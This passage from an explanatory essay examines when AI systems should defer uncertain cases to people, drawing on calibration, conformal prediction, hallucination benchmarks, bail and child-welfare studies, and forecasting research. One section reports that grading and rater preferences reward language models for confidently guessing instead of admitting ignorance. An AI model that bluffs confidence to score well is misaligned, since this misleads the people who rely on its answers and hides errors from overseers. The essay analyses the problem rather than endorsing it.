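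The 87% figure assumes a helper who always gives the right answer. This was reasonable here because much of the doubt was about what the person wanted, such as which side of a bowl to put a block on. But a doctor given a set of two diagnoses may pick the wrong one.

The person has a larger role in a later method, described in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025). The person first proposes a set of answers, and the AI system then removes unlikely ones and adds ones the person may have missed. The system applies one cut-off to the answers the person proposed and another to all others. The hospital would calibrate the first on past patients whose true diagnosis was in the doctor's set, and the second on those whose diagnosis the doctor had missed. It could then choose separately how often the system may discard a correct diagnosis and how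 often it must recover a missing one. On images, medical cases and numerical predictions, Noorani and colleagues found settings at which the joint sets beat both the person's and the machine's, by containing the true answer more often, by being smaller, or both.

Noorani and colleagues call the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones "fragile", partly because people change how they work once they have an AI partner. Their online version adjusts a cut-off after every case. With a target of one miss in ten, each miss loosens the cut-off nine times as much as each success tightens it, so the adjustments balance only when a tenth of cases are misses. But the system needs the right answer after each case, and a hospital may wait months for a diagnosis or never get one.

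### Calibration and ranking

A confidence figure can be good in two separate ways. It can be calibrated, and it can be good at *ranking*, which means that the cases with lower confidence are the ones where the errors are. Three versions of the hospital's system, all with the same 76 errors, show the difference:

| Version | Confidence on the 800 easier patients | Confidence on the 200 harder patients | Calibrated? | Errors among the 200 it is least sure of |
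|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same figure for everyone | 92.4% | 92.4% | Yes | About 15 |
| Overconfident | 99.9% | 99% | No | 60 |
| Accurate about both groups | 98% | 70% | Yes | 60 |

The version that gives everyone 92.4% doesn't help the hospital choose whom to send to the doctor. With the overconfident version, the hospital sends the right patients if it picks the 200 with the lowest confidence, but sends none of them if it picks everyone below 80%.

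Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. Once the hospital has enough past results, it can relabel "99%" as "70%" and use the overconfident version without further changes. Relabelling doesn't help the version that gives everyone the same figure, because all the patients would still share one figure.

AUROC, a common score for ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about errors. The version that gives everyone 92.4% scores 0.5, and the other two score 0.82.

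The Brier score combines calibration and ranking, so its results are harder to interpret. In their 2026 test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question had four options, so random guesses with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. (Newer models have since replaced all of these at the frontier.) Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and 0.117 at its standard one.

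One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The volunteer was better at spotting doubtful answers, at least on these questions, though one person is a very small sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro made up for it by knowing more, with 82.7% of its answers right against the volunteer's 70.5%. Someone who is right 70.5% of the time and always states 70.5% confidence would score 0.208, and the volunteer roughly halved that score by telling good answers from guesses. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, and its actual score was only 28% lower.

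### A test of AI metacognition

Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own judgments *metacognition*, and they have long had to deal with the fact that someone who is good at a task also finds it easier to know when they are wrong. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, brought their solution to language models. It starts from a measure of how well the model tells two kinds of thing apart:

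d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and a d′ of zero means the model does no better than guessing. The researchers then work out *meta-d′*, the d′ an ideal judge would need to produce the confidence ratings they observed. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the model's efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information the model had when it answered.

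The study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks: deciding whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. All three models are well behind today's best. Each judged 20,000 sentences for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

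| Model | Measure | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Efficiency | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | Ranking score | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Efficiency | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | Ranking score | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | Efficiency | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Mistral | Ranking score | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

All three models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, but none did so perfectly. DeepSeek's ranking score fell from 0.80 on the first task to 0.57 on the third, even though its efficiency was about the same on both. It still judged itself about as well, but it was much worse at spotting a missing "the", so it had less to go on when it rated its confidence.

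Efficiency is the fairer measure for comparing how well models judge themselves, and Servajean and Servajean recommend it for that purpose. A hospital deciding which patients to hand over needs the ranking score, because it wants to find errors, whatever the reason the machine missed them. Across the nine combinations, the ranking score rose and fell closely with d′. So confidence is likely to help least on the tasks a machine is worst at, where a person might have the most to add.

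Servajean and Servajean also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. On every task, GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer, and the other two models did so in most cases. A model can therefore adjust to the stakes without retraining, but these were simple two-way choices, and the study did not cover confident falsehoods.

### Whether current models hold back when they don't know

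Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on questions of fact and lets them decline to answer. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right. At a rate of 30%, the model would have declined or only partly answered the other 70% of those questions, and a system that passes such cases to a person could catch them.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives very high rates for late 2025, with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4. A year later, the rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The two years are not strictly comparable, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. But on the earlier questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor,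 GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and the figures together show roughly what each model does with 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
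| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

(The Gemini figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it would leave 22 errors unchecked. Gemini 4 Carbon would leave only 5, but it would send a person almost four times as many questions. Gemini 4 Argon's net score is outside the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right and must have declined to answer about half or more. Which model a hospital should prefer depends on how many questions its doctors can handle and how well they answer them.

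### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace confident falsehoods to training and grading. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it can't infer a person's birthday from their name. The researchers show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

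Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore has a reason to build a model that guesses.

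Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in every question and to take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam, with *c* equal to 1 − *t*. The net score from Artificial Analysis takes away one point for an error, which corresponds to a target of only 50%. A model could do well on it and still be far too ready to answer for a hospital's purposes.

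*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets Kalai and colleagues' explanation beside two rivals. One rests on a proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. The other rests on evidence that human raters, whose judgments steer later training, prefer responses that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that using a language model as the grader makes this worse. The proof is less damaging to deferral than it sounds, because a model can avoid a false claim by declining to make one. The raters' preferences are a bigger problem for Kalai and colleagues' remedy, since a model could still learn from its raters to sound sure even if every test changed its scoring.

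Researchers have tried both instructing and training models to account for their uncertainty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests stated scoring rules on open language models. As the title implies, a model that declines some questions is not necessarily following the threshold it was given, and a hospital that asks for 90% confidence needs a model that does. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) instead studies rewarding models during training for accurate confidence. The Brier score shows why this can work, because exaggerating confidence raises the expected penalty. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

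The large drop in hallucination rates since 2025 fits the view that guessing is a habit developers can train away, but it doesn't show which remedy was responsible.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

All of these methods estimate confidence from past cases, so they can fail badly on a new kind of case. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) gives the example of a heart-scan system that was trained on adults and reports 95% confidence in a diagnosis for a child. The 95% may have been accurate for adults, but nobody has checked it on children. The paper also describes a hospital whose new ultrasound device gives slightly higher readings, which lead the system to flag healthy patients as abnormal. Those false alarms waste doctors' time, but doctors do see them. If the system is confident in a wrong diagnosis for the child, a rule that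 sends only low-confidence cases to doctors will not send them that one.

A classifier's confidence can be misleading partly because it has to divide 100% probability among the diagnoses on its list. A patient whose illness isn't listed still gets one of those diagnoses, and may get it with high confidence if the symptoms are similar enough. Ren and colleagues' fifth option, "an option not listed here", partly solves this, but it helps only if the model selects it when it applies.

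Suppose 50 children join the 1,000 adults, and the system is confident about all the children but wrong about 20 of them. Its errors rise from 76 to 96, but the number among the patients it sends to the doctor stays at 60. The hospital might not notice the 40% error rate among the children from its overall figures, because the error rate among all the patients the system is confident about rises only from 2% to about 4%.

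Conformal prediction has the same problem, because its proof assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones, and a child among adults does not. Noorani and colleagues' online method would eventually loosen its cut-offs, but only after it had made errors and somebody had reported them. Another approach is to train a separate model to predict errors and to include some unfamiliar cases in its training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites earlier work in which this helped. The hospital could include children in that training, but the method offers less protection against kinds of patients nobody has thought to include.

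### How much of the total error deferral can reach

A ranking score can be turned into a number of errors. Suppose again that the hospital sends 200 of its 1,000 patients to the doctor and that the machine errs on 76. If the system gave only two levels of confidence, "sure" and "unsure", the ranking scores in this section would lead to these results:

| Ranking score | Where it comes from | Errors among the 200 patients |
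|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Confidence unrelated to errors | 15 |
| 0.55 | Mistral, missing "the" | 22 |
| 0.73 | GPT-5, speech or writing | 47 |
| 0.82 | The hospital's system | 60 |
| 0.87 | GPT-5, positive or negative | 68 |

So deferring a fifth of the cases could catch from under a third to about nine-tenths of the errors, depending on the model and the task. The range for current models on factual questions is just as wide. Of the questions each model failed to get right, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to answer about 31%, GPT-6 Astra about 49% and Gemini 4 Argon 96%. Argon reached that figure by declining to answer a very large share of all the questions.

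A doctor who sees an error may also fail to correct it. The better of the two doctors in the earlier example would correct only half of the 60 errors they saw, which is 39% of the machine's 76 errors, or 31% of its 96 errors when the 50 children are included. A doctor who never made a mistake would correct all 60, or 63% of the 96. The remaining 36 errors would be among the 850 patients whom the system was sure about and no doctor saw.

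## What a person may know that the machine does not

If a machine already uses its data well, a person can improve on its answers only by knowing something that is not in the data. A doctor may see that a patient's leg is swollen, or hear from a relative that the patient stopped taking their tablets last week. Economists call a fact *private information* when only one party to a decision knows it. Private information of this kind is the strongest factual reason for involving people in a machine's decisions.

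The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in 1954. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that there are almost no past cases to base a formula on, but a person understands at once that someone who has just broken a leg will probably not go to the cinema.

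Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, had gone much further in 1942, arguing that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. He thought that the delinquent either will or won't, and that someone who knew all the causes could say which. On this view, nearly all uncertainty about a person is reducible. Meehl's example requires only that a single fact sometimes outweighs the statistics.

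The formula in the example gives a 90% probability, so private information can matter even when a machine's confidence is high. But that confidence affects how strong a fact has to be to change the decision. Suppose the hospital's system puts the chance of a clot at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, and the hospital treats whenever a clot is more likely than not. The doctor notices a sign that the system's data don't reflect and that is twice as common in patients without a clot. The odds fall to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, and the decision changes. If the system had started at 95%, or 19 to 1, the same sign would have lowered the odds to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%, and the hospital would still treat the patient. To reverse that decision, the sign would have to be more than 19 times as common in patients without a clot. Minor observations therefore matter mostly in uncertain cases, while a fact as decisive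 as the broken leg can matter at any level of confidence.

### People see too many broken legs

The standard reply is that people think they see a broken leg far too often. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 10 wrong, 4 of them because of something like a broken leg. An observer who overrules it in only those 4 cases reduces the errors to 6. An observer who also overrules it in 16 other cases, on hunches no better than chance, will correct about one more error but make 15 right predictions wrong, for a total of 20 errors. Overruling reduces errors only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the observer picks, and this formula is wrong in only a tenth of all cases.

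Psychologists have compared *clinical* prediction, in which a person weighs the facts by judgment, with *mechanical* prediction, in which a formula does. About 20 studies had compared the two by 1954. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reported 136 and concluded that the formula was almost always at least as good as the person. The margin was often small. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found only "somewhat greater accuracy"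 for statistical methods.

These results are stronger evidence against people's ability to weigh facts than against their ability to find them. The comparisons mainly concern how to combine information about a person once somebody has gathered it, and people are much better at gathering it than at combining it. This suggests that the observer in Meehl's example could report the broken leg and use a formula to weight it, rather than overrule the formula. That works for facts that turn up often enough for their effect to be known. When a fact is too rare for that, somebody has to judge how much it matters.

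Giving people more facts does not necessarily make them as accurate as an algorithm either. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an experiment in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm did. The result was nearly the same under the original conditions, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. They were also more accurate when the descriptions of the defendants included more risk factors.

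### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Bail decisions are a good test of private information, because a judge has to predict what a defendant would do if released before trial, and courts record what released defendants do. But if a judge jails someone because of an alarming detail that no database contains, nobody learns whether the detail mattered. A researcher who assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same information on file is assuming that the judge's private information was worthless.

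*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so lenient judges release some people like those whom strict judges jail. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell in the simulations, and racial disparities could fall at the same time, which matters because judges might have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violence in particular or treating racial groups equally.

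Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that would replace them. But a court that keeps a human in the loop needs to know whether judges who see an algorithm's advice improve on it when they overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied this in a large city on the US East Coast, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges from late 2016 to early 2020. The city's simple algorithm added up points for things like age and past arrests, and recommended jail for about 16% of defendants.

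Judges received a report with the algorithm's recommendation and some facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless and whether a court officer had noted signs of mental illness. They usually decided based on this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overruled the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended jail.

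A strict judge will have fewer released defendants who misbehave simply because the judge releases fewer people. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

judge's effect = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends, the only things the law allowed these judges to consider. The second term includes some defendants whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate it. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing.

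They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The study's averages imply roughly these results for every 100 defendants:

| Who decides | Defendants released | Released defendants who commit misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, after seeing the algorithm's advice | 83 | 13.2 |
| The algorithm alone | 83 | 11.2 |
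| A random draw | 83 | 12.2 |
| Nobody, because everyone goes free | 100 | 14.7 |

The judges prevented 1.5 cases of misconduct by jailing 17 people, while jailing 17 at random would have prevented about 2.5. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than chance, but this estimate has a standard error of 14 points and is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The main result held up when they weighted offences by their cost to society and when they analysed defendants of different races, ages and levels of education separately.

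### Why a few judges did better

The judges who beat the algorithm overruled it about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. To isolate the effect of information the algorithm lacked, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used, then estimated how those predicted decisions would have turned out. Both groups' predicted decisions would have done almost equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm's. But the better judges' actual decisions beat the predicted ones and the other judges' fell short, so whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern helped the first group and hurt the second.

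Some of the weaker judges' mistakes came from how they weighed the information in the report. They were much less likely than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither was a good guide to misconduct. They also gave too little weight to the court officer's warnings, which were a good guide. In a survey, the weaker judges put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

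Irrelevant events affected the weaker judges too. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed.

These explanations are tentative. The researchers grouped the judges by their results, so the better group did well partly by definition, and some judges in it may just have been lucky. But luck can't explain all of the difference, because a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

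A court that wanted the fewest errors would let the better judges overrule the algorithm and hold the others to its recommendations. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the better ones, and experience, a law degree and political party did not predict who did well. The only characteristic that did was a career in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group. Public scrutiny does not seem to help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants more often just before the vote. The increase soon disappeared, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

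The bail algorithm is also primitive by current standards. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%. That model still could not read the officer's notes, but a language model could. Much of the judges' private information was private only because nobody had given it to the machine. Facts that nobody writes down, such as something a defendant's mother tells the judge in the corridor, would still be unavailable to it.

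### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence that people can correct a machine comes from a fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county introduced the tool in August 2016 to score calls to its child-welfare hotline from 1 to 20 according to the risk to the children. Hotline staff use the score, the call and the family's records to decide whether to order an investigation. For part of the time after the tool was introduced, faulty database queries gave it zeros in place of some of the records, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong.

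*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been for 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017 and compared them with what the staff did. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. If the staff had followed the screen blindly, calls with the same displayed score would have led to investigations equally often, whether or not the score was right.

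The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Social workers who visited the families decided to provide services in more than half of the cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other cases in the same range.

Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. For the riskiest calls, the tool displayed a label making investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed to skip it. Staff investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. They therefore corrected some of the errors, but 57% is still well above the 45% of calls that they investigated overall. The need for a supervisor's approval probably explains part of the difference, since it made scores that were too high harder to correct than scores that were too low.

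The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have displayed with the correct inputs. Even the correct score is only a prediction, so the results cannot show whether the staff did better than a working version of the tool would have. The staff also may not have noticed any errors. Someone who gave the score some weight, and otherwise relied on the call and the records, would produce much the same pattern.

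Even so, the staff protected families from a fault that a fully automatic system would have let through. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well. A county that removed access to the records to save time, or hired people who had only worked with the score, might lose most of the benefit of keeping a human in the loop.

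The hotline staff also had easier errors to correct than the bail judges did. Anyone with the file can spot a false zero in a family's history, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will flee.

### A false alarm and an airliner

Stanislav Petrov's doubts about the Soviet missile warning of 1983 came from background knowledge. The small number of missiles was evidence against an attack only for someone who knew something about military strategy. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Petrov also did not want to be the one to complete the destruction of the planet, even if the attack was real. This second reason was a moral objection rather than background knowledge, and it would have applied just as much to an accurate warning.

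Five years later, people made a fatal mistake despite having correct data. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the plane as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and they took it for an Iranian fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected an air attack.

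Petrov and the crew both interpreted a machine's data in light of what they already believed. Petrov correctly thought a real attack was unlikely, while the crew wrongly thought one was likely. The advice to trust your own understanding of the situation over the instruments would have led to the right decision in 1983, but doing so caused the harm in 1988.

The two incidents show that people sometimes correct machines and sometimes don't, but two cases are too few to establish which happens more often. People remember both because the stakes were extreme, and a writer could support either side by telling one story and leaving out the other. Estimating the effect of human judgment would require counting all the alarms over some period, true and false, and recording how often people accepted each kind. Neither incident comes with such a count. It is also hard to know what would have happened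 if Petrov had accepted the alarm, since his superiors might have doubted it too.

### When people and machines make the same mistakes

Petrov could correct the warning system because he and the system were prone to different errors. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false satellite reading, but it doesn't affect reasoning about strategy. *Error correlation* measures how far a person and a machine err in the same direction on the same cases. If it is high, a second opinion adds little, even from someone who is usually right, because that person tends to be wrong when the machine is.

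Byun and Wilder worked out how much shared error is too much. In their model, a person makes a forecast, then receives another from an AI system of unknown quality. The person can easily learn how the AI's forecasts relate to their own by asking for many of them, but learning how they relate to the truth is harder. A scientist who asks a language model which experiments will succeed, for example, has to run the experiments to find out how good the model's answers are.

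If the person knew how accurate the AI was and how its errors related to their own, they could benefit from any new information in its forecasts. Without that knowledge, a cautious person wants a way of combining the two forecasts that will beat their own forecast whatever the AI turns out to be like, within the range they consider possible. Byun and Wilder prove that when forecasts are scored by squared error and errors follow a bell curve, such a method exists if and only if

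γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

Here θ is the truth and φ_H is the person's forecast. The remaining symbols involve covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

- δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the person thinks possible. It stands for the least the AI might know.
- γ is the largest covariance between the AI's errors and the person's that the person thinks possible. It stands for the most error the two might share.
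- Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H) is the fraction of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise, unrelated to the truth.

In words, the shared error has to be smaller than the AI's minimum signal multiplied by the person's share of noise.

This comes from what the AI adds, which is its forecast minus what the person would have expected that forecast to be, given their own. In the worst case, the covariance of this remainder with the truth is the right side of the inequality minus γ. If that number is positive, the person can safely adjust their forecast a little in the direction of the remainder. If it is zero or negative, the remainder may be useless or point the wrong way, and the person cannot tell.

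Suppose δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise. The AI's forecasts are safe to use if γ is below 0.2. If γ is 0.1 and the AI's forecasts have a variance of 1, the largest guaranteed reduction in squared error is (0.2 − 0.1)², or 0.01. If 80% of the variation is noise, the limit on γ rises to 0.4 and the guaranteed reduction to 0.09. A noisier person therefore has more reason to use the AI. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition holds for any forecaster with some noise, as long as the AI's forecasts are sure to contain some information.

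Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. These models are newer than the tools in the bail and hotline studies but less capable than today's best. One set of questions came from ForecastBench, a test of forecasting real-world events, with 7,383 human forecasts. The other set required predicting the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. Byun and Wilder also tried several prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's, including one with an instruction to use contrarian reasoning.

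| Questions | Prompt | Error correlation | Squared error, human forecasts alone | Squared error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench | Contrarian | 0.498 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments | Contrarian | −0.338 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

The human forecasts in the table have been statistically corrected for their typical errors. The cautious combination barely reduced the error on ForecastBench. On the survey experiments, it reduced the error by about 3% with the ordinary prompt and 6% with the contrarian one. The contrarian prompt improved the combination even though it made the model's own forecasts of the experiments less accurate, raising their squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Someone who already has a reasonable forecast can gain more from a less accurate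 second forecast with different errors than from a more accurate one with the same errors. However, prompting did not reliably produce such a forecast. Of the 12 pairings of prompt and task that Byun and Wilder tried, only this one made the correlation negative.

People and language models could reason differently and still make errors with a correlation of 0.963. Two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will be off by the same amount in the same direction each time, however differently they reason. Some of the shared error on world events may come from chance of this kind, which no adviser could remove. The ForecastBench sample is also unusual because both the people and the model did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. That would give a squared error of 0.25, while the human forecasts had 0.514 and the model's had 0.451 before the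 correction. The correlation might be quite different on questions that people and models answer well.

The theorem guarantees only an improvement on the person alone. This is weaker than *complementarity*, where the person and the machine together do better than either does alone. When their errors are strongly correlated, most of the gain may come from replacing a poor forecast with a good one. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the combination beat the person only when the person's forecasts were noisier than the AI's. Byun and Wilder describe this as a step towards automation rather than complementarity.

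The mathematics is the same whichever forecast is the human one, so a hospital that has tested its machine thoroughly but knows little about its doctors can swap the labels. The doctor's opinion is then safe to use if the error that doctor and machine share is smaller than the doctor's minimum signal multiplied by the *machine's* share of noise. A noisier machine makes this condition easier to meet, so uncertainty strengthens the case for a human if the other quantities stay fixed, but they often don't. If the machine's forecast is uncertain because a scan is blurred, and the doctor reads the same scan, their shared error is likely to rise as well. If the forecast is uncertain because the outcome depends on chance, the doctor's signal is weak too. The condition is easiest to meet when the doctor has a separate source of information, such as an examination of the patient.

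## Whether people judge better in unpredictable situations

Many people believe that humans judge better than machines in unpredictable situations, even without private information. On this view, a machine that learned from past cases fails when the world changes, while people can adapt. If so, uncertainty alone would support premise 3, that a person would err less than the machine. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends one version of this view, arguing that simple human rules of thumb beat complex algorithms in an unstable world. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay defend another, arguing that better machine predictions make human judgment more valuable, above all in war.

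### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's *stable-world principle* holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. Chess is an example, because its rules stay the same and past games remain a good guide to the next one. When the world can change unexpectedly, he recommends *heuristics*, rules of thumb that deliberately ignore some information.

Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, distinguish three kinds of situation. Under certainty, people know every option and its consequences, and should use logic. Under risk, they know the possible consequences and can estimate the probabilities, so they should use statistics. Under uncertainty, in roughly Knight's sense, nobody can calculate the best choice. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought that probability theory did not apply even to planning a picnic, because something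 unexpected may happen. Neth and Gigerenzer argue that under uncertainty a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, contrary to the usual view that heuristics save effort but lose accuracy.

### Google Flu Trends and a single data point

*One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt in Behavioral Scientist from Gigerenzer's 2022 book, describes the best-known example. In 2008, Google's engineers announced Google Flu Trends, a system that used people's searches to estimate what share of doctor visits were for flu. They had sifted about 50 million search terms and tested 450 million algorithms before choosing one that used 45 terms. Its estimates lagged by about a day, so they were available sooner than the official reports.

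When swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009, the system missed it because it had learned to associate flu with winter. The engineers responded by raising the number of search terms to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the revised system overestimated flu-related visits in 100 out of 108 weeks, and Google shut it down in 2015. Gigerenzer blames instability in the viruses, which kept changing, and in people's searches, since many people looked up flu because they were curious about the news. The algorithm could not distinguish those searches from the searches of people who were ill.

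Gigerenzer and three colleagues compared Google's system with the *recency heuristic*, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the latest official figure, from a week ago. They used weekly data from March 2007 to August 2015, when flu accounted for 1% to 8% of visits, with an average of 1.8%.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predict no flu at all | 1.80 |
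| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| Recency heuristic | 0.20 |

Google's system therefore had about 79% less error than predicting no flu, and the heuristic had about 89% less. The early swine flu period doesn't explain the difference, since without it the error was 0.38 for Google's system and 0.19 for the heuristic.

A heuristic that uses only the latest data point can be more accurate than a system that relies on search data. Suppose the true share is steady at 2%, but news reports make people search for flu 50% more often than normal. A system that assumes a fixed link between searches and illness would estimate 3% and be off by one percentage point every week until somebody corrected it. The heuristic would be off by a point only in a week when the true share moved by a point, and it would start from the right figure again the next week.

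The heuristic never predicts a change, so it misses the first week of an outbreak. A hospital that wanted early warning might accept a larger average error to get it. Google's algorithm, as Gigerenzer describes it, also used search terms, while the heuristic used the official count of visits, so some of the heuristic's advantage may come from better data rather than from simplicity. A fairer test would have given last week's count to a complex algorithm too.

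### A machine can use the same rule

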